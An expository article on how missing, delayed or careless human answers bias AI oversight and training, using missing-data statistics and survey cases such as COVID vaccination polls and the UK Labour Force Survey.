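# Human non-response, delay and fatigue in AI oversight

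## What it means when an overseer does not answer

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people judge, correct or authorise what an AI system does. These overseers provide judgments that developers use to train a system, or decisions that the system needs before or while it acts. Many methods for training and supervising AI systems assume that overseers will answer the question they are asked, and in time. Often this does not happen. Survey statisticians faced the same problem long before chatbots existed, and they developed most of the concepts for handling it.

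Suppose a shop's chatbot explains the refund policy to a customer, and a box under the reply asks whether it was helpful, thumbs up or thumbs down. The customer may close the box because they dislike such requests, which is a refusal. They may have left the page before the box appeared, which is absence. They may answer the next day, after the developer has collected the week's ratings, which is delay. They may tap whichever thumb is nearer to get rid of the box. Or they may tap thumbs down because the refund policy is stingy, even though the chatbot described it correctly.

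Non-response is the absence of an answer that someone requested or that the overseer could have given. Refusal and absence are both non-response, and most logs show the same blank for each. A late answer is also a blank until it arrives, and remains one if it misses the developer's deadline. The reflexive tap and the verdict on the refund policy leave no blank because they are substituted answers, meaning replies to a different question or replies that the person gave without forming the judgment requested. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (Robinson, Tax and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system that gets no label receives a null value, so the gap is visible, but often nobody knows which of the labels it did receive are wrong.

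### Judgment in training and judgment at run time

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fitting chatbots to what people want, has two stages. Developers first collect human judgments of replies, such as ratings or choices between two replies to the same prompt, and train a reward model on them. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score that is meant to predict how much people would like the reply. The developers then have the chatbot generate new replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, often with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. This second stage uses the reward model's scores in place of judgments from the people who answered. If those people differ from the people who did not answer, the difference carries over into the scores.

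Some developers also use signals that users leave without being asked. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model whether a user copies a reply as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it, and Y is 1 if the user copies it. In this model, a copy means that the user liked the reply, but the lack of a copy could come from a satisfied user who does not copy, a dissatisfied user who would have copied something better, or a dissatisfied user who would not have copied anything. Users copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy lines from an open conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as disliked would therefore tend to score conversational replies too low.

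Approval at run time is different because a missing answer concerns a single action, which will either happen or not, whatever the average overseer thinks. An AI agent carries out tasks over many steps, for instance by running commands or sending email, and its developer or user decides which actions need permission. When the agent reaches one of them, the software pauses, displays the proposed action and waits for a person to approve or deny it. Passing a decision to a person in this way is called escalation.

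### Missing completely at random, at random, and not at random

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. That depends on what determines whether a value is missing, and statisticians now sort the possibilities into three categories. Let Y be the overseer's answer, X the information the system recorded about every request, and R an indicator that is 1 if the answer arrived and 0 if it did not. The response propensity is the probability that a given person answers a given request.

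Answers are missing completely at random (MCAR) when their absence is unrelated to anything in the data, so that P(R=1 | X, Y) = P(R=1). Robinson and colleagues describe an annotator (a person who labels data) who receives items in random order and does not finish them by the end of the day. The leftover items are a random sample of the queue, so the developer has fewer labels to train on but no reason to expect a distorted mix.

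Answers are missing at random (MAR) when their absence depends only on what the analyst observed. Formally, P(R=1 | X, Y) = P(R=1 | X), where R=1 means the reviewer answered, X is the observed data and Y is the answer. The name is misleading because response rates can differ widely between groups of requests. Suppose a reviewer answers 90% of requests to approve short changes to a program and 30% of requests to approve long ones, and the log records the length of each change. The missing answers are MAR if, among changes of the same length, the ones the reviewer skips are no better or worse than the ones they answer.

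An answer is missing not at random (MNAR) when its absence depends on what the answer would have been, even after accounting for the observed data. This happens when a customer rates a chatbot only if something has gone wrong, or when a reviewer puts off requests they would have refused, because a refusal means writing an explanation.

Whether missing labels are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR) depends on what the log records as well as on why reviewers skip items. Robinson and colleagues mention fraud reviewers, who may find emails with phishing links harder to judge than emails soliciting payment details, and may return no label when unsure. If the log records the type of email, and skipping within each type is unrelated to the verdict, the missing labels are MAR. If the log omits the type, and one type is more often fraudulent, they are MNAR.

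*What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) documents that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention MCAR and instead described data as "observed at random". Rubin defined MAR for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors mean a condition on every pattern that could have occurred. The two definitions can conflict. If every overseer happens to answer every request in some month, nothing is missing, so the data trivially satisfy Rubin's definition. They may still fail the broader definition, because unhappy overseers might have stayed silent.

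Missingness is ignorable when an analyst can reach a valid conclusion from the observed data without modelling the missingness. Rubin's conditions for this depend on the type of inference. Conclusions about how an estimate would vary over repeated samples require data that are both missing at random (MAR) and observed at random. For methods based on the likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the data, MAR is enough if the parameters governing silence are separate from those governing the answers. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) sets out the algebra. For a silent overseer, the likelihood adds up, over every answer they might have given, the probability of that answer times the probability of silence given that answer. Under MAR, the probability of silence is the same for every possible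 answer, so it moves outside the sum. The probabilities of the answers then add up to one, so the silent overseer has no effect on the estimate of the answers.

Ignorable gaps still distort a plain average. Suppose the earlier reviewer of short and long changes receives 100 requests of each length and would approve 80 short and 40 long, or 60% overall. The reviewer answers 90 short requests, approving 72, and 30 long ones, approving 12, for 84 approvals in 120 answers, or 70%. An analyst can recover the 60% by working out the approval rate for each length separately and then averaging over all 200 requests. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) proves that skipping this adjustment can also harm an algorithm that learns by repeatedly choosing among options. For any such algorithm that disregards the recorded variable, there is a MAR case in which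 its losses keep growing in proportion to the time it runs.

### A thousand replies and forty ratings

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, and half of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users leave a rating 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 6% of the time. The developer receives 10 positive ratings and 30 negative ones, so satisfaction appears to be 25%. The absent ratings are "missing not at random" (MNAR), because the chance that a user leaves a rating depends on what the rating would have been.

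The developer, however, sees only the 40 ratings and the 960 blanks. Quite different states of affairs would produce the same log:

| Users satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 15% |
| 97% | 1.0% | 100% |

Every row yields 10 positive and 30 negative ratings, so no test on the log can distinguish between the rows. In the 25% row, satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at the same rate, so ratings are missing completely at random and the raw figure is correct. In every other row, they are missing not at random (MNAR).

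Molenberghs and colleagues proved that for every MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a MAR model that fits exactly as well. An MNAR model can be split into a part describing what was observed and a part describing the missing values given what was observed. The data constrain only the first part, so replacing the second with the one that MAR implies leaves the fit unchanged, though it generally changes the predictions about the missing values. A developer who reports that an MNAR model "fits better" has therefore compared it with one particular MAR model, and some other MAR model fits just as well.

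Data can sometimes refute the assumption that values are missing at random (MAR). According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), certain versions of the assumption can be tested when at least two variables have gaps, for example a star rating and a yes-or-no question about whether the problem was solved. Passing such a test never verifies the assumption, so the case for MAR has to come from knowledge of how the gaps arose.

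Assuming that answers are missing at random (MAR) can still work well. Molenberghs and colleagues reanalysed a survey that the Slovenian government took about a month before the plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. Many respondents said "don't know", and the government had decided to count staying at home as a no. Treating every unknown as a no, and then as a yes, gave limits of 69.4% and 90.4% for the yes vote. MAR analyses gave 88% to 89%, and an earlier analysis that assumed answers were missing not at random (MNAR) gave 78%. The actual yes vote was 88.5%. Dropping everyone with an incomplete record gave 92.8%, above the upper limit, because some of those dropped had already answered one question in a way that made their vote a no. Developers who collect ratings of a chatbot seldom have a later result to check their analyses against.

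### Weighting, modelling and bounding

Inverse-propensity weighting divides each answer by the respondent's probability of answering, so an answer from someone with a 2% chance of responding represents 1/0.02 = 50 people. In the example, the 10 positive ratings count as 10/0.02 = 500 and the 30 negative ratings as 30/0.06 = 500, so estimated satisfaction is 50%, which matches the true figure.

The method needs every kind of overseer to have some chance of answering, because weights can only scale up answers that were received. It is also unstable when propensities are small or badly estimated, as Mahrooghi and colleagues warn. If 7 positive ratings had arrived by chance instead of 10, the same weights would have given 41%. Mahrooghi and colleagues also describe a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines the weights with a model of the answers and is accurate in large samples if either the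 weights or the model is correct. That helps under MAR, but the greater problem in the example is that the 2% and 6% response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users are unknown in practice. A log can show response rates for short and long program changes, but it doesn't record whether users who didn't answer were satisfied.

An analyst can instead model the missingness by stating how the chance of an answer depends on what the answer would be, and defending that assumption with outside knowledge. In the example, the analyst needs to know only the ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to satisfied users' response rate. Multiplying the odds of satisfaction among the ratings, 10 to 30, by this ratio gives the odds among all users. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, the odds are 1 to 1 and satisfaction is 50%. If the analyst knows only that they are between 1.5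 and 6 times as likely, satisfaction lies between 33% and 67%.

That range of ratios comes from *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), which tested this approach on simulated ratings of some 10,000 chatbot replies. Morandi and Viswanathan treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, with 62% of replies rated good, and then hid most of the scores, hiding bad ones less often than good ones. Only 26% of the remaining ratings were good. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, since topic does not explain why unhappy users rate more. A model with rough prior assumptions about how often people leave positive ratings, and how much more often they leave negative ones, gave an estimate of 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%.

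The result depended on the model's prior beliefs, which suited the test because the simulation drew most of its ratios from the region where those priors placed them. When Morandi and Viswanathan removed the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the same model was off by 12.5 percentage points, while plain weighting was almost exact. An operator who is wrong about how users behave would get a wrong answer from this method, though probably with a suitably wide interval around it.

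Worst-case bounds avoid such beliefs. The economist Charles Manski proposed them in 1989, and Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply them to election polls. For a yes-or-no answer,

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | R=1) × P(R=1) + P(Y=1 | R=0) × P(R=0).

The data give every term on the right side of the equation except P(Y=1 | R=0), the share of silent people who would have said yes, which can be anything from 0 to 1. In the example, the total is 0.25 × 0.04 plus an unknown fraction of 0.96. It is 1% if none of the silent 960 were satisfied and 97% if all of them were. The width of this interval equals the share of people who did not answer, so a larger sample with the same rates does not narrow it. Even with a million replies, the range would still be 1% to 97%. If the developer must name one number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint,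 here 49%, because it minimizes the largest possible error. That error is still 48 points, and the midpoint is close to the truth in this example only because the truth happens to be near one half.

An interval that wide is of little use to someone deciding whether to ship a chatbot. The statistician William Cochran considered similar bounds for surveys in the 1950s and gave them up for this reason. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defends them as the logical starting point because they require no assumption about the missing data. Assuming MAR would shrink the interval to a single number, but the result might be much less credible. An analyst can also try the many assumptions weaker than MAR and show how much each one narrows the interval.

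One such assumption is that some of the silence is unrelated to what the answer would have been. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studies a survey of HIV in Malawi in which some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. Treating those cases as unrelated to HIV status, and making no assumption about the rest, narrowed the bounds. The same approach can work for ratings. Suppose a server fault kept the rating box from appearing under 800 of the 1,000 replies, regardless of their content. The developer can then compute the bounds from the other 200 replies, of which 40 were rated and 160 were not. Satisfaction now lies between 5% and 85%. This is a practical reason to log whether an overseer refused, was away or never saw the question.

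Another option is to use evidence about the people who did not answer. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, use a language model to guess customers' satisfaction from their customer-service conversations, including conversations they never rated. The method can work with inaccurate guesses, provided that, among customers with the same true rating and the same recorded characteristics, the guess is unrelated to whether they left a rating. The guesses for silent customers must then follow the same error pattern as those for customers who did rate. Suppose the language model marks 80% of satisfied raters as satisfied, and 20% of dissatisfied ones. If it marks half of the silent customers as satisfied, then half of them are satisfied. With more rating levels, or less informative guesses, the method gives an interval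 instead of an exact share. In tests that combined real dialogues with simulated missing ratings, Chen and colleagues got intervals about 89% narrower than the worst-case ones.

### The default on silence

Weighting, modelling and bounding all concern averages. They can help a developer who is training a reward model or judging a chatbot's quality, but an agent cannot use them to determine whether a particular overseer would have allowed a particular deletion. A system that needs an answer to a specific request also needs a default on silence, which is the action it takes when no answer arrives, such as proceeding, stopping, asking someone else or waiting. It has a default even if nobody chose one. For example, software that pauses until somebody clicks waits by default.

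Training also has defaults, though developers may not think of them that way. Discarding unrated replies assumes that silent users resemble those who rated. Counting each uncopied reply as a failure, the practice Wang and colleagues warn against, treats every missing answer as a no. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes enter a missing outcome as a large negative reward. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, object that the result can then depend heavily on the size of a hand-picked penalty.

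When an action awaits approval, the choice between proceeding and stopping depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose an agent asks permission to delete old backups and hears nothing for an hour. Let p be the probability that the overseer would have refused, given that they have not replied. Let H be the harm from deleting files the overseer wanted to keep, and D the harm from holding back a deletion they would have allowed. Proceeding has the lower expected harm only if p × H is less than (1 − p) × D, or equivalently if p is below D/(D + H). If H is 20 times D, p must be below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

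A team can't safely estimate p from answered requests alone, because p concerns the unanswered ones. Concluding that p is 2% because overseers approved 98% of the requests they answered would repeat the mistake in the chatbot example. If overseers put off the requests that make them uneasy, p could be far above 5%, and the log would not show it. Stopping protects against that error, but only where stopping is safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may do more damage than one that finishes or undoes the move.

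### Asking more often

Asking again can fail to get an answer, even when the request places no burden on the overseer. In active learning, a training method in which the system selects the items whose labels would be most useful, it usually selects those it predicts with low confidence. Robinson and colleagues show how this can create a loop. The model has low confidence on some items because people rarely label them, so the system requests labels for those items and again receives none.

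Frequent requests can change both whether a person responds and how they answer. Someone who reads each of five permission requests in a morning may skim when there are fifty, and approve the last ones without reading them. This decline in scrutiny as alerts or permission requests increase is usually called alert fatigue or approval fatigue. A developer who tracks only the response rate will miss it, because an approval given without reading still counts as a response.

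Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the worked example wants more than 40 ratings, and so blocks the conversation until the user taps a thumb. All 1,000 users now respond. If 400 of them tap thumbs-up just to continue, and the other 600, half of them satisfied, answer honestly, the log contains 700 positive ratings and 300 negative. Because everyone responded, the worst-case interval shrinks to a single figure, 70%, which is 20 points too high. The developer can't correct it using the 2% and 6% response rates they might have learned from the old box, because those rates applied when users could ignore the question.

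## Surveys in which most people do not respond

The developer with 40 ratings for 1,000 replies cannot tell how far those ratings differ from the opinions of all users, and survey organisations usually have the same problem. In early 2021, however, several American surveys asked adults whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine while the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled state and local records of the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count from January to May.

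### Three surveys and one official count

Three surveys that recruited people in different ways all overestimated the share of adults who had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Delphi–Facebook, which Facebook ran with university researchers, invited people through their Facebook news feeds. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse sent invitations by text message and email. The news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos questioned members of a standing panel, which Ipsos recruits by post from a national list of addresses.

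| Survey | Average responses | Whom it could reach | Weighting variables besides age and gender | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | State, some unnamed attributes | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | The 81% of listed households with a mobile number or email address on file | Education, race and ethnicity, state, household size | 14 points |
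| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Ipsos panel members, including some without home internet | Education, race, region, income, metropolitan status, sometimes party | 4.2 points |

The official count was also flawed, because some states reported doses late. Bradley and colleagues used the CDC's figures as revised on 26 May and calculated how large the surveys' errors would be if those figures were still wrong by 5% in either direction. Delphi–Facebook would have overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 to 20 percentage points, Household Pulse by 11 to 17, and Axios–Ipsos by 1 to 7.

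A simple random sample of 250,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were a little wider because of weighting, but they were too narrow to show on a chart and were centered on the wrong number. Household Pulse's intervals missed the official figure in almost every wave. The Axios–Ipsos intervals, by far the widest, contained it in 10 of 11 waves.

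The two large surveys exaggerated the pace of vaccination because their errors grew from a few points in January. A constant error would have cancelled out when one month was subtracted from another. The surveys also ranked the states poorly in March, though they improved by May. Bradley and colleagues point out that the errors could have grown even if people's response habits had not changed. Early in the year, eligibility rules largely determined who was vaccinated. Once most adults could choose, vaccination depended more on personal disposition, which may also affect whether someone answers a survey.

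The 17 points include errors other than refusal. People who did not use Facebook never received an invitation (a coverage error). Facebook then invited only some of its users (sampling), and some of those ignored the invitation (non-response). Household Pulse had no mobile number or email address for about a fifth of households, and about 75,000 of the roughly one million people it selected answered. The gap between a survey and an official total combines all these errors with any false answers. The surveys also asked different questions. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one reply.

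Part of the coverage error can be measured. Ipsos gives tablets and internet access to panel members who have none at home, and 21 of them, about 1% of the sample, took part in a March wave. Leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point, which is a large effect for 21 people but much too small to explain the gap between Axios–Ipsos and the two bigger surveys.

Similar errors appeared in other countries. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a Facebook-recruited survey in India, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while a designed survey with a median of 2,700 responses overestimated it by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official figures for people aged 18 to 59. In 29 of them the error was larger than chance would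 explain, and the median error was 9.8 points. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other American online surveys, all small or medium-sized, and two missed the official figure.

### From response propensities to bias

The error that non-response causes in an average has a simple formula. Suppose a population has N people, and person i would give the answer Yᵢ and has response propensity pᵢ. The expected number of responses is the sum of the pᵢ, and the expected total of the recorded answers is the sum of pᵢYᵢ. With many responses, the respondents' average is therefore close to

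(sum of pᵢYᵢ) / (sum of pᵢ) = (mean of pY) / (mean of p).

Subtracting the population average, which is the mean of Y, gives the bias:

bias ≈ (mean of pY − mean of p × mean of Y) / (mean of p) = Cov(p, Y) / (mean of p).

The numerator of the last fraction is the covariance of propensity and answer. It is positive if people with higher values of Y are more likely to respond, and zero if the two are unrelated. In the chatbot example, the satisfied half of users (Y = 1) rated 2% of the time and the dissatisfied half (Y = 0) 6%. The mean propensity is 0.04, the mean of pY is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and the covariance is 0.01 − 0.04 × 0.5 = −0.01. Dividing by 0.04 gives −0.25, the gap between the true 50% and the 25% in the log. The number of replies does not enter the calculation, so collecting more of them under the same conditions would not change the gap.

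Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces each propensity with R, the indicator of whether the person's answer arrived. The formula then holds exactly, for any dataset and any way of collecting it:

respondents' mean − population mean = Cov(R, Y) / f,

where f is the share of the population in the dataset, n/N. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Writing ρ for the correlation between R and Y, and σ for the standard deviation of Y, turns the formula into Meng's identity:

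error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly people's answers correlate with whether they are in the dataset. The middle term depends only on the share of the population that responded, and σ measures how much people's answers differ. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and one response is enough.

### What 250,000 responses are worth

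The United States has about 255 million adults, so 250,000 responses cover about 0.1% of them, and the middle term of the identity is about 32. σ was 0.5 when half of all adults had received a dose. A correlation of only 0.01 therefore produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

To express this as an effective sample size, one can ask how small a simple random sample would have to be to go wrong by as much. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting that equal to the error in Meng's identity and solving for m gives

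m = n / ((N − n) × ρ²) = 250,000 / (254,750,000 × 0.0001) ≈ 10.

Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10, based on the correlations they had calculated from the official count. Meng had earlier estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large election study and supporting Donald Trump in 2016. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are only about as informative as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

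A correlation of 0.01 is not negligible here, because ρ can't be very large when 99.9% of people are missing from the data. Even if every respondent had been vaccinated, ρ would have been only about 0.03. An error of 16 points means that 66% of respondents had received a dose when 50% of adults had, so vaccinated adults were nearly twice as likely as others to end up in the survey. Differences of that size between groups are not unusual. Random selection followed by full response would typically keep ρ near 1/√N, about 0.00006 here.

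The identity can also mislead someone planning a larger survey, because ρ can change with the response rate. Suppose the surveyors double the responses to 500,000 by making everyone twice as likely to answer. Vaccinated adults are still nearly twice as likely to answer as the rest, so the respondents' average does not change and the error remains 16 points. If ρ had stayed at 0.01, the error would have fallen to 11 points, but ρ rises along with the response rate. The covariance formula is the better guide in this case because it uses people's propensities to answer.

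Nor can anyone compute ρ from the responses. Bradley and colleagues obtained it by working backwards from an error they already knew.

### Low response rates and bias

The response rate is not a good measure of a survey's quality, even though a large survey can be badly wrong because few people answer. The US National Academies cite a 2008 meta-analysis in which Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 59 specialised studies of non-response and found very little correlation between non-response rates and measured bias.

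The covariance formula shows how this can happen. In a population where half the people have jobs, a survey answered by 10% of those with jobs and 10% of those without has a response rate of 10% and no bias. If 50% of those with jobs and 90% of those without respond, the response rate is 70%, but the survey puts employment at 36%. Reminders for the first survey might work better on people who are at home during the day. If they raise the response rate to 20% among people with jobs and 30% among those without, the overall rate rises to 25%, but the employment estimate falls from a correct 50% to 40%.

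Bias also varies between questions in the same survey, since the answers to each question covary differently with the propensity to respond. A survey could overestimate vaccination by 14 points and still give an accurate estimate of something unrelated to both vaccination and survey-taking. But Bradley and colleagues argue that once a sample has proved unrepresentative on one question, researchers who use it for other questions need to give a reason for trusting those answers.

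Low response is still a risk, despite Groves and Peytcheva's result. Worst-case bounds are 90 percentage points wide at a 10% response rate and 30 points wide at 70%. A lower rate makes a larger error possible, but the actual error depends on who did not respond.

### The UK Labour Force Survey

The UK gets its official rates of employment, unemployment and economic inactivity (neither working nor looking for work) from the Labour Force Survey. The Office for National Statistics approaches each selected household five times, three months apart. The survey's response rate fell from 47.6% in the summer of 2013 to a low of 14.6% a decade later (Thomas, 2026, *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable*).

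The number of people in the dataset fell from about 84,000 in late 2019 to about 44,000 in the third quarter of 2023, partly because the ONS cut the number of newly selected addresses in July 2023 from 155% of the pre-pandemic level back to 100%. The ONS suspended publications based on the survey from October 2023 to February 2024, and from 2024 they were no longer accredited official statistics.

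By the first quarter of 2026 the response rate in Great Britain had recovered to 25.1%. In May 2026 ONS published this breakdown:

| Outcome | Wave 1 | Wave 5 | All waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded | 33.4% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| Refused outright | 32.6% | 49.3% | 44.7% |
| Refusal to headquarters | 0.9% | 19.3% | 10.2% |
| Refused for a temporary reason | 8.7% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| No contact | 24.4% | 5.4% | 13.2% |
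| Refused a further interview | n/a | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Outright refusals accumulate because interviewers do not return to a household that has refused for good, but the household still counts in later waves. The code "Refusal to headquarters" is supposed to mean that a household wrote or called to decline. But during and after the pandemic, the ONS also gave this code to households that had produced no interview in two consecutive waves, so that overstretched interviewers would not try them again. It ended the practice in December 2025. Some of the refusals in the table are therefore probably households that nobody had reached.

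People who leave the survey differ from those who stay. Among those who had dropped out by wave 5, 11.3% were in their twenties and 22.7% were economically inactive, compared with 7.2% and 36.4% of those who answered all five times. Weighting by age corrects part of this difference, but it cannot correct a tendency for working people to drop out more often than inactive people of the same age.

The ONS raised its payments to respondents, hired more interviewers and, in January 2024, brought the number of new addresses back up to 155% of the pre-pandemic level. In July 2026 the ONS counted 80,078 people in the dataset, nearly as many as in late 2019. Much of that recovery came from asking more households. The first wave yielded 8,586 household interviews across the UK in early 2026, compared with 8,963 in late 2019, even though the ONS was approaching over 50% more addresses in Great Britain.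 The larger sample brought the confidence intervals for employment and inactivity back to their earlier width, but those intervals, like Delphi–Facebook's, measure chance variation and not bias.

The count of 80,078 also includes about 11,200 people who were not interviewed that quarter. If someone who answered in one quarter is unavailable in the next, the ONS may reuse their previous answers once. Another adult in the household can also answer on someone's behalf, and these proxies gave 36.6% of adult responses, including 95.3% of those for 16- and 17-year-olds.

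A staffing error in May 2026 showed that carried-forward answers can hide missing responses. The ONS had too few telephone interviewers for several weeks, yet the dataset for March to May still held around 80,000 people because old answers filled the missing places. To estimate the effect, the ONS took earlier periods and replaced a similar share of real answers with carried-forward ones, repeating this 10,000 times for each period. The employment, unemployment and inactivity rates rarely changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. An interviewer shortage probably has much less to do with whether a household's members have jobs than a refusal does. In a separate check, removing about 4,000 carried-forward records and reweighting the rest changed the employment rate by 0.18 percentage points, though this assumed that the affected households resembled everyone else.

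### Payroll records and a delayed replacement

Employers report wages and tax to the government through a system called Pay As You Earn. For a study published in September 2026, ONS linked these payroll records to individual survey records to see whether the survey contained too many or too few employees. The survey had too few in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and too few again after that. Applying the same correction to every year would therefore have made the figures for some years worse.

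In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) report that adding the payroll totals to the survey's weights raises the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points and hardly changes the rates for 2025. The Resolution Foundation's *Get Britain's Stats Working* (2024) had already argued that true employment was probably well above the survey's figure. The ONS research also finds that the survey understated employment in early 2024, but by less. Linking individual records allowed the researchers to separate non-response from differences in how the survey and the payroll data define an employee, which is not possible by comparing totals alone.

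Different sets of linked records can give conflicting estimates of non-response bias. Earlier ONS work compared respondents and non-respondents in two such sets. One comparison implied that the survey overstated employment in England and Wales by 93,000 people, and the other that it understated employment by 110,000.

As better response reduces a survey's bias, some of the improvement looks like change in the population. *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that the survey showed the number of employees rising by 314,000 over the year, while payroll records showed a fall of 92,000, and that the ONS thought survey improvements had probably inflated the growth. That explanation does not fit easily with the finding that little bias remained in 2025. The linked data stop at the end of that year, so they cannot show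 whether employees have since become over-represented, as they were during the pandemic.

The ONS plans to replace the survey with the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which people complete online unless they need a telephone call or a visit. Its core questionnaire should take about 15 minutes. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) made twelve recommendations for the change in 2025, and judged in its *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) that the ONS had fully met four and partially met the other eight. An assessment in July 2026 found that the new survey was not ready. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) schedules the next full assessment for July 2027 and, if the evidence supports it, the switch for November 2027. Until then the ONS has to run both surveys, which it says lowers the quality of each. The strain of running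 both partly caused the May staffing error.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

Weighting can correct a sample for characteristics that the analyst has recorded and can compare with the population. Delphi–Facebook did not weight on education. In late March 2021, 21% of its weighted sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. Less educated adults were less likely to be vaccinated. Household Pulse's vaccination rates by education level suggest that weighting on education would have lowered Delphi–Facebook's vaccination estimate by about 3 percentage points, when its total error was about 11 points.

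Household Pulse did weight on education, race and ethnicity, but was still 14 points too high in May. Its respondents must have differed from other adults of the same age, education and race, plausibly in political affiliation or rural residence. However, census agencies may not ask about party preference, and there is no agreed figure for all adults to weight to.

In the reverse experiment, Bradley and colleagues weighted an Axios–Ipsos wave only by age and gender. Its overestimate grew from one point to two, while Delphi–Facebook's was 11. Most of Axios–Ipsos's advantage in that comparison came from whom it had recruited rather than from weighting.

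Heavy weighting makes estimates less precise, even when it reduces bias, because a few respondents then count for many people. Household Pulse's weights reduced the precision of its 75,000 responses to that of about 16,000 equally weighted ones. Weighting improves an estimate only if the reduction in bias outweighs this loss of precision.

An outside benchmark can reveal an error that the responses alone would not, and it can also be used to correct their weighting. From June 2021 the AP–NORC poll, another American survey, weighted its COVID-19 questions to the CDC's vaccination count, which made its own vaccination figure match that count. This weighting improves other answers only to the extent that they are related to vaccination. The payroll adjustment in the UK has the same limit. It changed the employment rate but had much less effect on unemployment, because payroll records show who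 has a job but not whether everyone else is looking for one.

A chatbot's developer has no official count of satisfied users, but could build a small benchmark by picking 200 conversations at random and sending those users reminders until 180 have answered. With 20 answers missing, the worst-case bounds on the share of satisfied users would be 10 percentage points wide, compared with 96 for the original log. Sampling error would add about 7 points either way. Some of the 180 might also give a careless rating just to stop the reminders.

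## Paid annotators who quit, rush or answer another question

Many developers pay people to judge an AI system's outputs instead of waiting for users to volunteer ratings. They often recruit these annotators on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people pick short online jobs from a list. Payment brings in more answers, but annotators are usually paid only if they finish the job. An annotator who finds the material upsetting or dull can quit and lose the fee, or click through to the end to collect it.

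### Experiments that lose different people from each group

Psychologists who run experiments on the same platforms assign participants to groups at random, so the groups start out alike and any difference at the end should come from the treatment. This reasoning fails if the two groups' tasks lead different kinds of people to quit. In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran standard psychology tasks online and found that 30% to 50% of participants quit before finishing.

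They then showed that unequal dropout can produce absurd findings. In one experiment, participants imagined applying eyeliner or aftershave, and eyeliner appeared to cause weight loss. In *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, Collins puts the weight difference between the groups at about 23 pounds and attributes it to who had quit. Women made up 43% of the people left in the eyeliner group and 30% of those left in the aftershave group. If men weigh 30 pounds more than women on average, that 13-point gap accounts for only about 4 pounds (0.13 × 30). The rest must have come from other differences between the people who stayed in each group, or from chance.

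Dropout can produce a false finding that is hard to catch because it sounds reasonable. Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it in writing, and then asked for it again. Nobody quit the group that wrote nothing, but 36% quit the group that had to write, and most of those who left opposed gun control. Their absence made it seem that explaining a position made people less favourable to gun rights. The researchers knew the views of those who quit because participants had stated a position before the writing task.

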